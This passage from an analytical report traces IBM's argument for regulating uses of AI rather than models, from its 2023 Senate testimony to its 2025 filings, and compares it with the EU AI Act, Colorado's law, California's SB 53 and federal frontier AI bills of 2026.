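Use still mattered once Anthropic had decided to act. It chose organizations that would use the model for defense, and the later safeguards treated some requests differently from others. A law could work the same way, with a model's capability triggering the duty and the intended use helping to decide who gets access. The wrench comparison doesn't account for this, because wrenches aren't capable enough for their makers to have to choose the first customers. But IBM has acted on similar reasoning. Montgomery told the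 Senate that IBM's ethics board was central to the company's decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and that the board considered "the risk posed by the technology" as well as the debate about its use.

Anthropic made its decision voluntarily, and a competitor might have chosen differently. Government control can also work badly if the criteria are vague, because developers don't know what to prepare for. ARI (2026), which favors rules for the most advanced models, reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

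### Rules for companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. For example, a law might apply to a company because of how much it spends on AI research, and would then regulate how the company manages risk across all its work.

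This avoids some of the problems with thresholds. A small change in training can move a model across a threshold, while a company's size changes slowly and is easier to check. A company can also create risks before it has a product, such as by using a powerful model internally or failing to protect it from theft. A rule that applies only once there is a commercial use would come too late to address either risk.

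The weakness of regulating only large developers is that a small company could build something dangerous, particularly as training gets cheaper, or adapt a powerful model that someone else has released. Rules for large developers would also do nothing about an employer that misuses an ordinary hiring tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to frontier AI, so lawmakers could adopt it for developers and keep use-based rules for employers and banks. In that case, IBM's only mistake would be to treat use-based rules as sufficient.

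### IBM's interest in the answer

IBM has a commercial reason to prefer use-based rules. It sells technology to businesses rather than consumers, as Montgomery told the Senate, so the heavier duties would often fall on its customers. IBM also develops its own models, called Granite, and promotes open models that others can build on. More than 100 organizations had joined IBM's AI Alliance with Meta, according to Reuters Plus, the news agency's studio for sponsored content. Licensing would be awkward for open models because a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

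Precision regulation could also hurt IBM, since strict duties on banks and employers could make them buy less of its AI. OpenAI had commercial interests too. Gary Marcus, the third witness at the Senate hearing, warned that heavy regulation could "keep out the little players", which would benefit a leading company like OpenAI. Altman gave the same warning and asked for rules that spared smaller companies. If a commercial motive were enough to refute an argument, it would count against both licensing and precision regulation.

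IBM's interest does justify checking the claims that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. For example, Montgomery said that IBM's "AI Factsheets" help clients understand how its models work and perform. A regulator could check this by asking banks and employers what information IBM and their other suppliers gave them, and whether it was enough to test the system they bought.

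## Has IBM kept to its position, and have lawmakers adopted it?

IBM still argues that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology. But in 2025 it stopped asking Congress to require impact assessments, the main legal duty in its 2023 proposal, and asked for voluntary ones instead. It has also signed several commitments that apply to AI models regardless of how they are used. Lawmakers have split. The European Union (EU) put rules for uses and rules for models into one law, Colorado chose use-based rules, and California and the leading proposals in Congress focus on the most advanced models.

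### Krishna's three tenets

In the autumn of 2023 Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, reduced the company's position to three tenets. He set them out in an article for Inquirer Business, *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023):

- Regulate the risk of AI, not algorithms.
- Make those who create and deploy AI accountable, "not immune to liability".
- Support open innovation, not a licensing regime.

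The first tenet restates precision regulation, and Krishna called it that too. He offered semiconductors as a precedent, writing that governments never licensed the invention of new chips but regulate when, where and how people use them. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because American export controls on chips also depend on how powerful the chips are. A similar rule for AI would depend partly on the model itself.

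On liability, Krishna argued that an employer accused of discrimination can't escape the charge by blaming its software, and that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be held responsible for the harm. Montgomery had told senators in June that IBM saw no need for a new liability framework. The two statements are compatible because Krishna opposed immunity but didn't argue for new grounds to sue. He contrasted AI with social media, whose companies have broad legal protections, according to a news report, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*. He admitted that this "doesn't probably make me very popular".

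The third tenet was firmer than what IBM had said in May, when Montgomery told Senator Graham that some AI tools might "potentially" need a license. Krishna ruled out licensing because he thought it would raise costs, hurt small and open-source developers and risk "regulatory capture", in which the leading companies shape the rules meant to control them. Montgomery had been answering on the spot, so Krishna may have been correcting her answer more than changing IBM's policy.

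### What changed in 2025

IBM made a bigger change on February 28, 2025, when it answered the Trump administration's request for ideas on a national AI plan. Its response, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which Montgomery signed, repeats the argument that AI is a tool and that "we do not regulate the underlying tools". But Montgomery had told the Senate that companies "should be required to conduct impact assessments" for higher-risk uses, while the 2025 response lists "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)" as a possible control, along with bias testing and openness about the results. The privacy association IAPP highlighted the same request from IBM in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*.

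An employer that ranked job applicants with AI and skipped the assessment would have broken the law under the 2023 proposal but not under the 2025 proposal, although discrimination law would still apply. IBM had in effect gone back to its 2020 paper, which also left bias testing to companies.

IBM kept other parts of the proposal, some in weaker form. It still wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI, and it still wanted official definitions of high-risk uses, now along with prohibited ones. Disclosure of training data, the model-based part of the 2023 proposal, remained on the list of possible controls, but IBM recommended "incentivizing" transparency about data, not requiring it. IBM also wanted new rules to cover only what existing law leaves out.

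IBM's tone had also changed. In 2023 Montgomery told senators that AI "cannot be another era of move fast and break things", but in the 2025 cover letter she recommended "a permissive regulatory regime". IBM gave no reason for the shift. The simplest explanation is that it was writing to a new administration that disliked regulation, though by then it also had state laws to worry about.

David Cox, who heads AI models at IBM Research, testified to a House financial services subcommittee that September. Cox (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. David Cox*, advised Congress to "regulate applications, not just technology". For example, a model that summarizes company filings should face different rules from one that trades on its own. "Not just" was probably loose wording, though taken literally it leaves room for rules on the technology too. Cox wanted regulators to rely on their existing powers, and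 suggested that the most consequential risk of AI in finance may be using it too little. He asked for transparency requirements but not for mandatory impact assessments. The transparency requirements would let companies and regulators find out whether they can test a model for accuracy, what decisions it influenced and what safeguards it has.

Cox's recommendations omit liability, as do the regulatory proposals in the February filing. Neither document withdraws Krishna's second tenet, but IBM had stopped pressing it where it was most likely to matter.

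IBM's support for federal override of state laws grew stronger over the same period. Montgomery already wanted it in June 2023. In 2025 IBM introduced its request with the words "perhaps most importantly", warned that many state bills would "wreak havoc" on the American AI industry, and asked the administration to make override a near-term priority. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed override among IBM's main requests.

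In 2023 IBM proposed a national law that would replace state AI laws and make assessments mandatory. Two years later it again asked for a national law to replace the state ones, but this time with only voluntary assessments. People in a state that already required assessments would lose a protection and get little in return.

### IBM and rules on models

The EU's AI Act is the most important law that imposes duties on IBM's own models. IBM's explainer, *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union*, names its Granite models as an example of what the Act's general-purpose rules cover. Once the law existed, Jean-Marc Leclerc, IBM's EU affairs director and a co-author of the 2020 paper, said the priority was to make the rules work, according to TechFinitive's *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative*. He also wanted the EU to protect open AI. *EU AI Act* (Friedrich,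 2025), an IBM presentation in Oslo, treated general-purpose models and high-risk systems as the law's two areas of regulation and promoted standards and tools as the key to complying with both.

IBM also signed the code of practice that helps developers meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) lists IBM among the first signatories on August 1, 2025, the day before those duties began. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and a third on safety and security only for developers of the most advanced models. IBM signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

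IBM's signature on the code is weak evidence that the company now supports model-based rules. The code is voluntary, but companies have to meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply. The safety chapter probably requires little of IBM for now, because the Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and IBM's Granite models are small by the standards of the leading developers.

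IBM's voluntary promises are harder to reconcile with its argument. In 2023 it joined a White House pledge that included a promise to test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to decide in advance what level of severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

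IBM could fairly reply that its tenets are about legislation and that the Seoul promise is not a law. That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't justify the claim that the technology is the wrong thing to examine, because a company can't keep the promise without examining the model before customers have it.

IBM gave a partial answer in its 2025 filing, writing that new approaches to the risks of foundation models "may be warranted at some point", but that it was too early for "untested solutions". It opposed export controls on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, needed to run a copy) and wanted controls on hardware instead. As evidence, it cited a July 2024 federal report on open models and a 2024 RAND study that found leading models gave would-be biological attackers no advantage over ordinary internet searches. Neither can settle what governments should do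 about models like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted two years later because of its hacking ability. If IBM objected because evidence was lacking, its objection should have weakened since.

Groups that IBM belongs to took the lead on California's two bills about advanced models. SB 1047, from 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and to withhold one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance publicly supported a veto because of the burden on open-source developers, and the trade association BSA wanted amendments. The California Assembly's June 2024 analysis lists BSA's position but does not list IBM among the bill's registered opponents.

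The pattern was the same with SB 53 in 2025. BSA (2025) opposed the bill for regulating "a single technology", foundation models, without policies aimed at high-risk uses. This is almost exactly IBM's argument, but BSA's members also included Microsoft and OpenAI, and a trade association's letter does not prove what each member would have said alone. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis again lists BSA among the opponents and IBM on neither side. Given its federal filing, IBM probably agreed with BSA, but the filing does not show how strongly IBM felt about either bill.

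### The ethics board and facial recognition

IBM says it has the ethics official and ethics board that Crowder recommended. Montgomery told the Senate that she co-chaired the board, which reviewed uses of technology, ran internal training and worked with a network of staff across the company. She cited IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition as an example of the board's influence.

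Krishna had announced that withdrawal in a letter to Congress in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. He wrote that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software and opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

In August 2023, The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had since signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office. The platform would let police and immigration officers match faces and fingerprints against stored records. IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. It said the system was not for mass surveillance and could not take in video, which a system normally needs to pick a face out of a crowd.

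IBM's reply is consistent with the wording of its 2020 letter. A system built for one customer and one task is not a general-purpose product, and IBM had argued against blanket bans on facial recognition before it withdrew. But many people who read the letter must have thought IBM was leaving the business, and the company did little to correct that impression. Matching one face against many was also the function IBM had singled out when it asked for export controls.

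IBM's own standards are a better test of the contract than whether it broke a promise. Montgomery named law enforcement as a use that needs "robust and transparent" bias testing, with continual retesting by whoever deploys the system. If IBM and the Home Office test the platform this way and publish the results, the contract fits precision regulation well. Crowder's advice to have an ethics board doesn't help in judging the contract, because a company can follow it whatever contracts the board approves.

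### What lawmakers chose

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses of AI and general-purpose models. It bans some uses and sets strict requirements for others, such as hiring and credit, which is close to what IBM proposed. Every developer of general-purpose models also has to document them and have a copyright policy, and developers of the most advanced models have to manage severe risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers include demanding access to a model or recalling it, which goes well beyond the disclosure Montgomery had recommended for developers.

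Colorado came closest to IBM's 2023 proposal. As passed in 2024, its law covered AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required deployers to carry out impact assessments and developers to give them the information they needed to do so. It also let people appeal against a decision, which IBM had not suggested.

In February 2025, IBM warned the White House that some state measures could take effect "as soon as 2026". Colorado's law was then a year from taking effect. IBM did not name Colorado, but the override it wanted would have replaced the state law most like its own earlier proposal with voluntary assessments.

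Employers can hardly treat the 2024 text of Colorado's law as settled. The legislature postponed the start to June 2026, and the law became the subject of a court fight. In October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* still called Colorado "the test case" in the struggle between the states and Washington.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted the case for use-based rules but later signed a model-based law. When he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Fortune, 2024), and he asked for a bill about AI in high-risk settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53 (California Governor's Office, 2025), which applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used.

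SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

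Newsom changed his mind less than it seems, because SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. The law mostly requires disclosure, though companies must also follow their own plans. Montgomery's 2023 request that developers disclose how they build their models is closer to SB 53 than one would expect from IBM's slogan.

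Other states have moved in both directions. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that they were dropping broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, in favor of narrower ones. Some of the narrower bills cover particular uses, such as chatbots for children or AI in the workplace, while others require developers to take steps to prevent a catastrophe.

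The debate in Washington has been as much about who should regulate AI as about what the rules should be. President Trump's framework of March 2026 would override state laws on developer liability and avoid creating a new regulator, as IBM would presumably like. But it would also shield developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), which conflicts with Krishna's second tenet, that developers should not be immune.

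BSA (2026) suggested a compromise in which a federal law would override state laws only on the issues it addresses. This resembles Montgomery's 2023 position and would give Congress a reason to legislate on an issue before taking it away from the states.

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In return, developers of the most advanced models would have faced reporting duties and mandatory outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The draft offered IBM some of the override of state laws it wanted, but through model-based rules and with the audits it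 had asked the White House to avoid. In August a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned in Fortune (2026) that the dispute over state laws could block a federal framework that the country needed anyway.

By early December Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, none of them law. According to Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three are therefore mainly model-based, though they differ in how far they go:

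- The FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revised bill, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

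The MONITOR Act conflicts most plainly with IBM's tenets, because requiring approval before release is a form of licensing. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which may resemble Krishna's 2023 request that lawmakers hold the creators of AI accountable. But his examples were of discrimination and fraud, where someone has put AI to a bad use, rather than of a model doing something nobody intended.

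None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed any of them unchanged, California could keep SB 53 and add to it, and IBM would be subject to federal rules on models as well as the state rules it had hoped to replace.
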